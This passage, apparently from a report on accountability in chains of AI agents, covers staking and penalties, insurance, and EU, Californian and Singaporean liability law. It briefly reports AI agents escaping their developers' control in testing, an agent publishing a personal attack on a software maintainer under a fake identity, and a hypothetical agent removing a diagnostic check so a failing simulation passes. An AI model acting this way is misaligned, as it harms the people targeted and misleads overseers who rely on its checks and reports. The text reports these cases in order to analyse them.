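The Irregular cases show that the fault can lie in the shared test environment itself. Companies that set one up should agree in writing who isolates it from the internet, who verifies the isolation before each run and who can stop a test. A verifier from outside the firm that built the environment would be less likely to repeat that firm's mistakes.

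Other failures appear only in the combined behaviour of many agents in live use. Reid and colleagues imagine a market in which one seller cuts its price slightly and thousands of shopping agents switch to it at once. The surge leads the seller to raise its price, and the agents move together to the next seller. Every agent works as designed, so every local check passes. Algorithmic trading contributed to a similar disturbance, the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American shares, although language models played no part.

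A monitor that combines data from all participants can detect such movements and signs of collusion, and can slow or pause trading. A marketplace's operator could run one, but the bank's supply chain has no operator. The only companies likely to see a pattern across several supply chains are suppliers that serve many of them. Irregular was in that position because it alone had a direct relationship with all four developers. Large suppliers may therefore be the most practical place for monitoring, but each has an obvious conflict of interest when reporting its own faults.

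Companies also have to tell one another what they find. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that have already become news, and Reid and colleagues note that concern for reputation keeps less publicised failures out of them. The number of unreported incidents could be large. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public but had admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The larger figure includes events that were not successful attacks. *Fortune* counted more than 100 incidents across the leading developers by mid-October, according to Financiarul, but counts that use different definitions aren't comparable.

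An agreement can require participants to report incidents to one another and to plan a joint response in advance. The choice of what triggers a report matters because an intrusion that happens to do no harm can reveal the same fault as one that does. Google kept its breaches from the public because they had caused no damage. A duty to report any action outside an agent's authorised scope would cover both harmless and harmful intrusions.

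Deadlines need the same attention, because each company in the chain notifies its own client in turn. If each has 72 hours to do so, the bank may hear of the supplier's fault six days after the supplier does, and a client at the top of a chain with five links may wait 15 days. Contracts can avoid this delay by giving every supplier an emergency contact at the top of the chain, but the fintech then has to tell its supplier who the client is.

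## Collateral and penalties along the chain

Even after the bank learns that a wrong exchange rate came from the data supplier, it can't recover its loss from the supplier, because the two have no contract. Ruan proposes recursive staking as a remedy. Each company that accepts delegated work locks tokens, called its stake, in a fund belonging to its customer. After a breach, the company automatically forfeits some or all of its stake, which is called slashing.

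In the bank's chain, the fintech posts a stake with the bank, and the supplier posts one with the fintech. If the bank's adjudicating body detects a breach by the supplier, the bank takes the fintech's stake and the fintech takes the supplier's. Every penalty follows an existing contract, so the bank doesn't have to pursue the supplier directly. Ruan calls this an "Accountability Cascade" and argues that it gives each company a financial reason to monitor the companies it hires.

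He describes the cascade without saying whether customers may keep the forfeited tokens. In the examples below, customers are assumed to keep them and, unless stated otherwise, a company whose breach is detected is assumed to lose its whole stake.

### Who bears a loss of $1 million

Suppose the supplier's error costs the bank $1,000,000. The fintech had staked $200,000 with the bank, and the supplier had staked $50,000 with the fintech.

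| Company | Loses or forfeits | Recovers | Bears in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Fintech | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Supplier | $50,000 | Nothing | $50,000 |

The supplier made the error and bears 5% of the loss. The fintech did nothing wrong and bears three times as much.

A company in the middle of the chain bears the difference between the stake it posted and the stake it holds. If the fintech had demanded $200,000 from the supplier, it would have borne nothing and had no financial reason to monitor the supplier. If it had demanded $250,000, it would have made $50,000 from the breach. Ruan's argument therefore works only if each stake is smaller than the one above it, so blameless companies pay part of the penalty by design.

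### The condition for honest work

Ruan gives each agent a utility function, which measures what it gains from a task:

*U* = *R*(*q*, *t*) − *C*(*e*) − *S*(*d*)

*R* is the reward, which rises with the quality *q* of the work and falls with the time *t* it takes. *C* is the cost of the effort *e*, and *S* is the expected penalty for a deviation *d* from the agreed specification. Ruan then states that honest work is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by deviating alone, if and only if the following holds for every deviation:

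E[*S*(*d*)] > E[*R*(*d*) − *R*(0)]

Here *R*(0) is the reward for following the specification and *R*(*d*) is the reward after a deviation. The condition compares the penalty with the change in reward, but it leaves out *C*, even though agents often cut corners to save effort.

Ruan's own utility function gives the corrected condition. Let *e*₀ be the effort that honest work requires and *e*₁ the lower effort of a shirking agent. An honest agent that never suffers a penalty gets *R*(0) − *C*(*e*₀), while a shirking agent gets *R*(*d*) − *C*(*e*₁) − *S*(*d*). Honest work pays better if:

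E[*S*(*d*)] > E[*R*(*d*) − *R*(0)] + *C*(*e*₀) − *C*(*e*₁)

Suppose the supplier can save $20,000 a year by skipping a check on its quotes, with a 30% chance that somebody detects this and traces it to the supplier. The rates usually look the same either way, so the fintech pays the same fee. With a stake of $50,000, the expected penalty is $15,000. This satisfies Ruan's condition because the supplier's reward doesn't change, but it fails the corrected one because the penalty is less than the $20,000 saved. The supplier still gains $5,000 on average by skipping the check. To deter it, the stake must exceed $20,000 ÷ 0.3, or about $66,700.

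Ruan acknowledges that his sketch "does not constitute a proof of incentive-compatibility", and leaves collusion, unequal information and repeated dealings to later work. The missing term is easy to add, but without it the formula sets stakes too low wherever the gain from a breach is saved effort. Such gains are probably common among agents, since a cheaper model can produce output that looks much like an expensive model's.

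The cascade partly solves the problem in this example. If the supplier skips the check, the fintech has a 30% chance of a net loss of $150,000, or $45,000 on average. It would be cheaper for the fintech to pay the supplier $20,000 to run the check, or to demand a higher stake. Paying for the check works only if the fintech can verify that it took place, and demanding a higher stake works only if the supplier can afford it.

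### How large a stake is enough

*Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (Barbaccia, Vhaduri and Dibbo, 2026) includes the saved effort in a formula for a sufficient stake from companies that run AI models for others. The stake is the saved cost minus any pay lost through poorer quality, all divided by the chance of detection times the share of the stake that a breach forfeits. If the fintech paid by measured quality and skipping the check cost the supplier $8,000 in fees, a stake of $40,000 would be enough. If skipping it cost $20,000 or more, no stake would be necessary.

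The table shows how the required stake changes when one assumption in the original example changes.

| Change to the example | Stake needed |
|---|---|
| None: 30% detection, whole stake forfeited | $66,700 |
| On detection, the supplier also repays the $20,000 it saved | $46,700 |
| On detection, the supplier also loses $30,000 in future profits | $36,700 |
| An honest supplier has a 5% chance of losing its stake by mistake | $80,000 |
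| The chance of detection is 10% | $200,000 |
| A breach forfeits a third of the stake | $200,000 |
| A breach forfeits 5% of the stake | $1.33 million |
| Nobody can detect the skipped check | No stake is enough |

The row on repayment follows *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a model of dishonest reporting in supply chains. If a company that is caught also has to repay its gain *g*, and *p* is the chance of detection, the stake only has to exceed *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The supplier's existing $50,000 would then be enough. The fintech could arrange the repayment by withholding $20,000 of the supplier's fee. The model does not account for companies covering for one another, which would lower the chance of detection and raise the stake required.

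Future business can also replace part of the stake. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) studies networks whose members supply services such as storage and lose both collateral and standing when they fail an audit. Let *K* be the stake, λ the share of it forfeited for a failure, Φ the future income lost through a failure, and δ the weight a member gives to that income. In the paper's model, honest work is at least as profitable as cheating if λ*K* + δΦ ≥ Γ. Here Γ is the largest ratio, over all forms of cheating, of the gain to the increase in the chance of failing. In the basic example, Γ is $66,700.

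A supplier with a good reputation may not need to post a large stake, but a good reputation doesn't guarantee effort. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models markets for AI agents and finds that an agent's effort falls as its reputation rises, because further gains in reputation bring in less new business.

Penalties that take only part of the stake make deterrence much harder. Ruan provisionally sets the penalty at 5% of the stake per violation, with a range of 1% to 15%. At 5%, the supplier would lose $2,500 of its $50,000 stake per detected breach, or $750 on average for each year of skipped checks. Ruan worries that harsher penalties would discourage companies from taking part, but an average penalty of $750 can't offset a saving of $20,000.

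*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) points out that partial penalties also weaken with each breach, because a company that keeps cheating has less and less at stake. Suppose each detected breach forfeits half the stake, and the supplier starts with $133,300, just enough for the expected penalty to offset what it saves by cheating. After one forfeiture, $66,700 remains, so the next breach carries an expected penalty of only $10,000, and from then on cheating pays. Removing suppliers whose stake falls below a minimum doesn't help much, because they can cheat until then. The paper shows that forfeiting the whole stake solves this problem. Qazi assumes another remedy, barring a company from working until it has restored its stake in full.

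The last row of the table is the most serious for a supply chain, because the bank can inspect little of the work. Experience with storage and wireless networks suggests that the problem also arises in practice. Filecoin takes collateral from members that fail to prove they are storing data, and Helium has members' wireless hotspots verify one another's coverage. According to Qazi, both networks have still suffered substantial attacks from members that faked their locations or traded with themselves.

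### Suppliers that can't afford the loss

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed companies and people that can't pay in full for the harm they are liable for. They tend to take too little care because they won't have to pay for part of the harm.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of the $1 million error without the $20,000 check. The check saves the chain $50,000 a year on average, so somebody ought to run it. But a supplier with assets of $300,000 can't lose more than that, even if a court always holds it liable for the whole loss. The check therefore saves the supplier only $15,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the supplier skips it. The supplier would need assets of more than $400,000 for the check to be worthwhile.

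A stake has two advantages over a lawsuit, although it doesn't give a poor supplier more money. The supplier can't spend or move the stake before the claim, and the customer can take it for the breach itself, without waiting for harm to occur. In this example, somebody detects the skipped check 30% of the time, but the error occurs only 5% of the time. A stake slightly above $66,700 therefore deters the supplier, although liability for everything it owns does not.

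For the same reason, laws often require companies to have a minimum level of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, gives driving, construction, banking and the transport of hazardous waste as examples. Shavell argues that these requirements can lead parties to take more care and to stay out of activities that are too risky, but may also exclude parties with few assets from activities worth doing. A high stake could likewise exclude suppliers with few assets, even those that are more careful than their larger rivals.

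### The cost of locking up capital

*AgentCity*, a later design that Ruan co-wrote, gives figures for this cost. For a task worth $100,000 that an agent could steal in full, the required stake is about $376,000. The stake is nearly four times the task's value because the design assumes an 80.5% chance of detection, and an agent that is caught loses only a third of its stake. An honest agent gets the stake back, so its cost is the return it could have earned elsewhere. At 5% a year, this is about $52 for a one-day task.

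The supplier's service runs all year, so at a 10% annual cost of capital, a stake of $66,700 costs it $6,670 a year. It can add that to its price. To guarantee the bank's whole loss, the fintech would have to lock up $1 million with the bank and the supplier another $1 million with the fintech, at a combined cost of $200,000 a year. The expected loss would be only $50,000 a year even if the supplier never ran its check. Each further link would add $100,000 a year, because every company has to post collateral against the same loss.

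Posting enough collateral to deter a breach is therefore affordable, but posting enough to compensate for one is expensive. The prototype stakes in *AgentCity* are much too small even for deterrence. *AgentCity* notes that, at the lowest risk level, they deter only breaches with an expected profit below about 10 cents. It also warns that realistic stakes might leave the riskiest work to companies with plenty of capital.

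*AgentCity* suggests that smaller companies could pool their stakes. This would spread the penalty as well as the cost. If ten suppliers share a pool equally, one that skips its check loses a tenth of the forfeited amount, unless the other nine can recover their losses from it.

### When nobody can tell whose fault it was

The cascade works only when one identifiable company is at fault. In the earlier example, where the supplier and the fintech read "timestamp" differently, both companies followed their own rules, and either could have prevented the error.

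Bengt Holmström (1982) studied this kind of problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Suppose the supplier and the fintech can each add $30,000 to the value of their joint service by spending $20,000 on care. The bank sees only the final result, and the two companies share its value equally. A company that spends $20,000 on care gets back only $15,000, so neither spends it. Holmström showed that, in his general model, no way of dividing a team's whole output among its members leads all of them to put in the right effort.

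His solution requires an outsider who can take money from every member of the team. If the value of the service falls by $30,000, each company must pay $30,000, whoever was careless. Each then bears the full cost of its own carelessness, but the penalties add up to twice the loss, so the outsider must keep the surplus.

The bank could try this by holding stakes from both companies directly and taking from both whenever a rate is wrong. A careful company would then pay for the other's mistakes and want a higher fee in return. The bank would also profit from errors if it kept more than it actually lost, so a neutral fund should hold the excess.

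### Forfeiture by mistake

Qazi identifies an advantage of automatic penalties. A customer who depends on a supplier may threaten a penalty but then prefer to forgive the breach, whereas software imposes the penalty regardless.

Software carries out the penalty even when the finding is wrong, and the tools that trace failures to a step are still often wrong. In Qazi's model, deterrence depends on how much more likely a cheating company is to fail an audit than an honest one. If honest suppliers lose their stake by mistake 5% of the time, this difference falls from 30 percentage points to 25, and the required stake rises to $80,000. An honest supplier then expects to lose $4,000 a year and must either charge more or leave. Qazi proves that no pass-or-fail system of this kind can deter cheating, however large the stake, if cheating doesn't make failure more likely.

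Very large penalties can also make suppliers too cautious. A supplier that fears losing its stake might withhold every rate that moves sharply, leaving the bank without rates on the days it most needs them.

In a cascade, a single wrong finding makes both the fintech and the supplier lose their stakes. In *AgentCity*, software can freeze an agent automatically, but only authorised people can lift the freeze, and they can record it as a false alarm. The bank and the fintech could limit the damage by treating collateral the same way, with software blocking a stake at once and people deciding later whether its owner forfeits it. The delay would do the bank little harm, because the supplier can't withdraw the money in the meantime. The fintech's contracts should also require both forfeiture decisions at the same time, or the fintech could lose $200,000 to the bank while the supplier is still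 contesting its own $50,000.

### Collateral that changes in value

Ruan's stakes are in $NETX, his foundation's token, which he writes is not a monetary instrument "managed for price stability". If the token's price halves, the supplier's stake falls from $50,000 to $25,000 and the expected penalty from $15,000 to $7,500, while the saving from skipping the check remains $20,000. To keep at least $66,700 at stake after such a fall, the supplier would have to post $133,300 at the start.

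The price may also fall when the customer most needs the collateral, since a widely publicised breach could damage confidence in the whole network. Every company in the chain would then have to top up its stake at the same time. Ruan acknowledges that collateral posted at every link may amplify shocks, and plans to calculate how long a chain can safely be.

Much of this problem is avoidable. Ruan allows companies to state what they owe one another in stablecoins, tokens designed to track an ordinary currency. He doesn't say whether they may also post their stakes in stablecoins, and some stablecoins have failed to track their currency. The bank and the fintech already have a contract and know each other, so they could hold dollars in escrow, with a third party keeping the money until the agreed conditions are met.

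### Indemnities, caps and insurance

Most companies that buy services rely on indemnities and liability caps rather than asking for a stake. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, and a cap limits what each party can owe. Software contracts often set the cap at one year's fees.

The next table applies these arrangements to the same $1 million loss. The supplier has assets of $300,000, and the fintech can pay any claim in full. The fintech's annual fee is $120,000, and the supplier's is $40,000. In the insured cases, the supplier has a $1 million policy and pays the first part of any claim itself. The last column shows the supplier's average annual cost from skipping the check, to compare with the $20,000 it saves. This column uses the 30% chance of detection for stakes and the 5% chance of an error for the other arrangements, and assumes that the bank traces every error.

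| Arrangement | Bank bears | Fintech bears | Supplier bears | Insurer bears | Expected cost of skipping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes of $200,000 and $50,000 | $800,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | – | $15,000 |
| Full indemnities | $0 | $700,000 | $300,000 | – | $15,000 |
| Indemnities capped at a year's fees | $880,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | – | $2,000 |
| Full indemnities, supplier insured above $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 | $950,000 | $2,500 |
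| The same, with an $80,000 stake covering the supplier's part | $0 | $0 | $80,000 | $920,000 | $24,000 |

Full indemnities protect the bank, but they bankrupt the supplier and leave the blameless fintech with most of the loss. A fintech that understood this would refuse to sign without a cap on its liability, and a cap would shift most of the loss back to the bank. Ordinary insurance compensates everyone but gives the supplier hardly any reason to run the check. Only the last arrangement both compensates the bank and makes the check worthwhile for the supplier, because the stake penalises a skipped check even in a year without an error.

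Shavell's 2005 article concludes that compulsory liability insurance tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they can't. An insurer could ask for records of the supplier's checks and charge more if any are missing. Like the bank, it would have difficulty knowing whether the records were true, but it could make an audit a condition of the policy.

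### What insurers cover

Some insurers are limiting how far their existing policies cover AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harm caused by advertising, so the clauses would rarely affect a purely financial loss like the bank's.

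The supplier's professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in its services, matters more here. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI tools, including agents. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Permission to offer an exclusion doesn't show how many policies contain one.

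Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re insures the performance of AI systems against agreed measures. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses how well a system performs, and the policy pays out if the system later falls below that level and causes a loss. This assessment gives the insurer some of the information Shavell considers necessary, but it measures the system, so it might not reveal that people at the supplier had stopped checking the data.

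Insurers also have to consider how many claims could arrive together. They can cover a $1 million loss by spreading it over many customers whose losses are unrelated, but if thousands of companies' agents run on the same model, a single fault could cause losses for all of them in the same week. Insurers therefore have reason to keep limits low or exclude faults in the underlying model, and either would leave companies in the bank's chain to cover part of the $1 million themselves. The bank needs to know what the supplier's policy excludes, and it can require that information only through its contract with the fintech.

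## Legal responsibility when no one controls the chain

Collateral and insurance cover only what the companies arranged. Recovering the rest of a loss takes a legal claim, and every company in the bank's chain has a defence. The supplier published its file once a day, as its contract required. The fintech passed the rate on in the agreed format. The bank checked the format, which was all it had a right to check.

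### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson argued that officials are responsible for outcomes they helped to cause, however many others contributed, unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and spreading the blame over the whole government.

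Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied the idea of many hands to software and counted it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse responsibility with liability. Nissenbaum distinguished accountability from liability but wanted both. She recommended strict liability for defective software, under which a producer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

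Separate companies control different parts of an agent supply chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, studied systems that several companies produce and operate together, linked by flows of data. Each company can see only as far along the chain as what they call its accountability horizon. For example, a bank can see the fintech it works with but not the fintech's data supplier. Chains also cross borders, so companies can operate from wherever their legal duties are lightest.

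A review of the paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that most proposals for regulating algorithms assume some company has power over the system's inputs, structure or outputs, when often no single company does. The bank can't make the supplier explain anything, whereas Thompson's officials worked for one government, which could order an inquiry and make them attend.

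### The argument from knowledge and control

Some lawyers infer that the law shouldn't place the whole burden on one company. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, make the fullest recent case for this view. Their argument has five steps:

1. A company can fairly answer for a harm only if it could foresee the harm and, at the same time, had the means to prevent it.
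2. In an AI supply chain, foresight and the means of prevention often lie with different companies.
3. So no company has both for everything that happens in the chain.
4. A company shouldn't bear the burden of something it could neither foresee nor prevent.
5. So no company should bear the whole burden.

The evidence for the second step is good. A model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how each customer will use it. A company that adapts the model for an industry is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The final user knows how the model will be used but may never hear of its weaknesses. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why this knowledge isn't passed on. Suppliers keep it confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products interact. The misread "timestamp" field is an example of the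 third.

The paper's conclusion is milder than the fifth step suggests. It would leave primary responsibility with the regulated user and add duties for each supplier based on its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research, but the paper recommends more regulation of AI suppliers, including Microsoft, so its conclusion doesn't obviously serve Microsoft's interests.

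The first step is the weak point, because it is plausible for blame and punishment but much less so for compensation. Employers pay for their employees' negligence even when they could not have foreseen it, and manufacturers pay for defects that careful inspection would have missed. Reed and colleagues mostly discuss regulators and sanctions, where fairness to the defendant matters most.

Regulators have been unsympathetic to companies and public bodies that plead a lack of control. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that it had not understood the model well. As Reed and colleagues recount, the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its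 output is responsible for it.

Tying responsibility to control also gives companies a reason to divide control. In Ruan's design, agents check before a job starts that no single principal controls more than 40% of the reasoning behind it. This is a sensible way to keep one partner from dominating the others. But if a principal had to control the whole job to be responsible for it as a whole, nobody would be responsible for any job that passed the check.

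Making liability depend on what a company knew creates a similar problem, because it would penalise companies for monitoring their agents closely. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that a company that does so can no longer plead ignorance, while one that barely monitors its agents still can.

### One defendant for the victim

The main alternative is joint and several liability. The victim can recover the whole loss from any company that is liable for it, and that company can then claim contributions from the other liable companies.

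Suppose a customer of the bank sells a house in Germany and asks the bank to convert €1 million into Singapore dollars. The conversion uses an exchange rate of 1.46 instead of 1.49, so the customer receives S$30,000 too little. Suppose a court then holds all three companies liable, attributing 60% of the fault to the supplier, 25% to the fintech and 15% to the bank. By then the supplier is insolvent and can pay nothing.

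| Rule | Customer bears | Bank bears | Fintech bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | S$18,000 | S$4,500 | S$7,500 |
| Joint and several liability; the bank pays and absorbs the supplier's share | S$0 | S$22,500 | S$7,500 |
| Joint and several liability; the bank and the fintech divide the supplier's share in proportion to their own | S$0 | S$11,250 | S$18,750 |

When each company owes only its own share, the customer bears the risk that a company it has never heard of will fail. Joint and several liability moves this risk to the companies that did business with the supplier, directly or through the fintech. It also saves the customer from having to sue in three countries and prove who did what.

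Defenders of the control argument reply that, in the second row, the bank pays five times its share. The bank might then refuse to work with small suppliers, including careful ones. Its right to contributions from the other companies is also worth little if it can't prove what happened inside them.

But somebody has to bear the loss, and the bank is better placed than the customer to do so. The bank chose the fintech, profited from the service, could have negotiated its terms and can spread the cost over many customers. This argument is convincing for a bank dealing with a fintech, but less so when the supplier is one of a few large model developers. Reed and colleagues expect such suppliers to resist making promises about autonomous behaviour, and point out that a user may not know what information to ask for.

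Joint and several liability also does nothing for the customer if no company was at fault, because it divides a loss among companies that are already liable. In the timestamp case, every company followed its own reasonable rules, so a court might find no negligence anywhere. Only strict liability would then give the customer a claim, and some scholars have proposed it for algorithmic systems because of the problem of many hands.

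The control argument and the case for a single defendant can be reconciled because they can apply to different relationships. The law can make one company strictly liable to the customer for the whole loss, then divide that loss among the companies according to what each knew and controlled. Parts of European law already work this way.

### Paying afterwards and preventing beforehand

A more radical view is that in some arrangements nobody can be held accountable, however hard people try. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, call this constitutive unaccountability. They drew on 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that produce it. One is the diffusion of responsibility between organisations. Another is recursive diffusion, in which agents create further agents faster than anyone can trace who is responsible for them.

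Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. An OpenClaw agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after the agent's proposed code was rejected. The agent had a website and accounts under an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, but acknowledge that it may be an extreme case, since they consider it the most autonomous publicly documented agent system.

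The chain behind that agent had five layers, connected by a software licence that disclaims all liability. The disclaimer can limit claims by people who accept the licence, but it doesn't by itself take away the rights of an outsider whom the agent harms.

"Regardless of effort" also covers less than it seems to, because Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a scale. At one end, existing measures, such as naming a responsible person inside a company, are enough. In the middle, accountability requires new rules or incentives. Accountability is conceptually impossible only at the far end, because an AI system can't experience punishment or remorse. They accept that even there, the law can make a human party liable regardless of fault. The bank, the fintech and the supplier are all legal persons that courts can order to pay, so their chain isn't at the far end.

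Making a company pay for harm does not necessarily stop its agent from causing it. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) notes that human operators know a bad decision could damage their careers. An AI agent has no career to protect, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. He calls this accountability asymmetry. In one of his examples, an agent told to rescue a failing physics simulation could make the run finish by loosening a tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, and no fear of consequences would restrain it.

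DeBardeleben considers the objection that we don't hold autopilots accountable either, only the companies that make and operate them. He thinks this is partly right, but that liability then has to shape the system before the agent acts, because otherwise it mostly takes effect after the damage. He recommends having a separate process review the one that proposes an action, with narrow permissions, staged changes and a way to undo them.

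He writes about one institution that runs its own agents. In the bank's chain, a judgment against the bank has to change the bank's contract with the fintech, and then the fintech's contract with the supplier, before any engineer adds a check for old quotes. If either contract stays the same, the bank may pay for the failure without making the next one less likely.

Corporate law offers a way to shorten this path. Tomašev and colleagues note that the law assigns liability to a firm as a single entity, even though many people act for it, and suggest similar structures for groups of agents. An incorporated joint venture already has such a structure, but a cascaded supply chain doesn't. Its companies have usually chosen separate systems partly to avoid being responsible for one another's actions.

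### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties along a chain, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work.

Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a tool, service or component for it must also specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of most free and open-source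 components are exempt from this requirement.

Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check that any input data it controls is suitable, monitor the system and keep its logs. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. Reed and colleagues observe that most of these are duties of care. A deployer must ensure that monitoring takes place, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no harm will occur.

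As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Other parts of the Act already apply, including the requirement that developers of general-purpose models give documentation to companies that build on their models. Reed and colleagues note that this information is generic, because a developer can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

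Even after 2027, the Act will do little about the wrong exchange rate, because converting currencies and reconciling ledgers are not on the list of high-risk uses. If the bank instead built an agent that used the fintech's rates to assess loan applications from individuals in Germany, the bank would be both provider and deployer of a high-risk system, and would need a written agreement with the fintech. Article 25 doesn't clearly require the fintech to make a similar agreement with the data supplier. An applicant who lost a loan because of a wrong rate couldn't claim damages under the Act, which relies on regulators and fines.

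### Controllers, processors and sub-processors

European data protection law applies further down the chain. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. These roles fit the joint venture and the supply chain fairly well.

| | Joint venture | Cascaded supply chain |
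|---|---|---|
| Usual roles | Joint controllers, under Article 26 | Controller, processor and sub-processors, under Article 28 |
| What the companies must agree | Who performs which duties | The processor's instructions and safeguards, with the same obligations for each sub-processor |
| Whom an affected person can sue | Any of the controllers | The controller, or a processor that broke its own duties or went beyond its instructions |

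The bank and the auditor decide together what their reporting system does, so they are probably joint controllers of any personal data in it. This may hold even though the auditor's agents see only proofs, not the raw transactions. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a joint controller doesn't need access to the personal data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), it limited joint control to the operations that the parties decide on together. That limit helps partners in a modular federation who each run their own module.

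If the bank sends customers' account details to the fintech for conversion, the fintech is its processor. Under Article 28, the fintech can't bring in a sub-processor without the bank's authorisation. It must impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor, and it stays fully liable to the bank if the sub-processor doesn't meet them. Here the law requires the arrangement that the exchange-rate contracts lack. The bank can object to a new sub-processor, so the accountability horizon moves at least one link further away.

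Article 82 of the GDPR adds a right to compensation. If several controllers or processors are responsible for damage caused by the same processing, the affected person can claim the full amount from any one of them. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares, which depend on their responsibility for the damage. A company avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible.

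An agent can change its principal's legal role. Under Article 28, a processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use. If the fintech's agent starts to train a model on the bank's requests, the fintech probably can't defend itself by saying that none of its staff made the decision. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing an agent able to make such decisions is itself a decision about the processing, so the agent's autonomy is no defence.

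These rules apply only where personal data is processed. The data supplier sells exchange rates and receives no information about customers, so it is neither a controller nor a processor. The customer who lost S$30,000 could argue that the bank broke the GDPR's accuracy rule by recording a wrong balance, provided the regulation applies to the bank's work for that customer. But that claim would address the bad price only indirectly.

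### The limits of product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) comes closer to the strict liability that Nissenbaum proposed. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if the victim cannot prove carelessness. Makers of defective components can also be liable. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

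A patient injured by a faulty dosing agent could claim under these rules, but the bank and the customer who lose money because of the exchange rate can't. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes the bank. The customer is excluded because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used professionally, but not purely financial loss.

A further obstacle is that information isn't a product under the directive. The fintech's conversion software could count as defective if it had a bug, but it worked correctly on an old number, which is information. In the *Krone* case (2021), the Court of Justice had already held that printing a harmful health tip didn't make a newspaper a defective product.

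In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement, and it later did so. Claims for purely financial loss therefore still depend on each country's law.

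### California and Singapore

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault. In a California court, then, the fintech couldn't blame its agent for accepting an old rate, but it could blame the supplier. The law doesn't settle who should pay, so the problem of many hands remains.

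Singapore has issued guidance instead of legislation. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit in advance what their agents can do, make specific people accountable for them, and divide obligations with their suppliers by contract. Organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. The framework is voluntary and gives the customer no new claim, although a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful bank does.

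### Claims over the wrong rate

Without a special statute, the bank and its customer can rely only on contract and negligence. Suppose Singapore law governs the customer's contract with the bank, and English law governs the contracts further down the chain. The bank promised the customer the current market rate, the fintech promised the bank rates no more than an hour old, and the supplier promised the fintech a file once a day.

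| Claim | Basis | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
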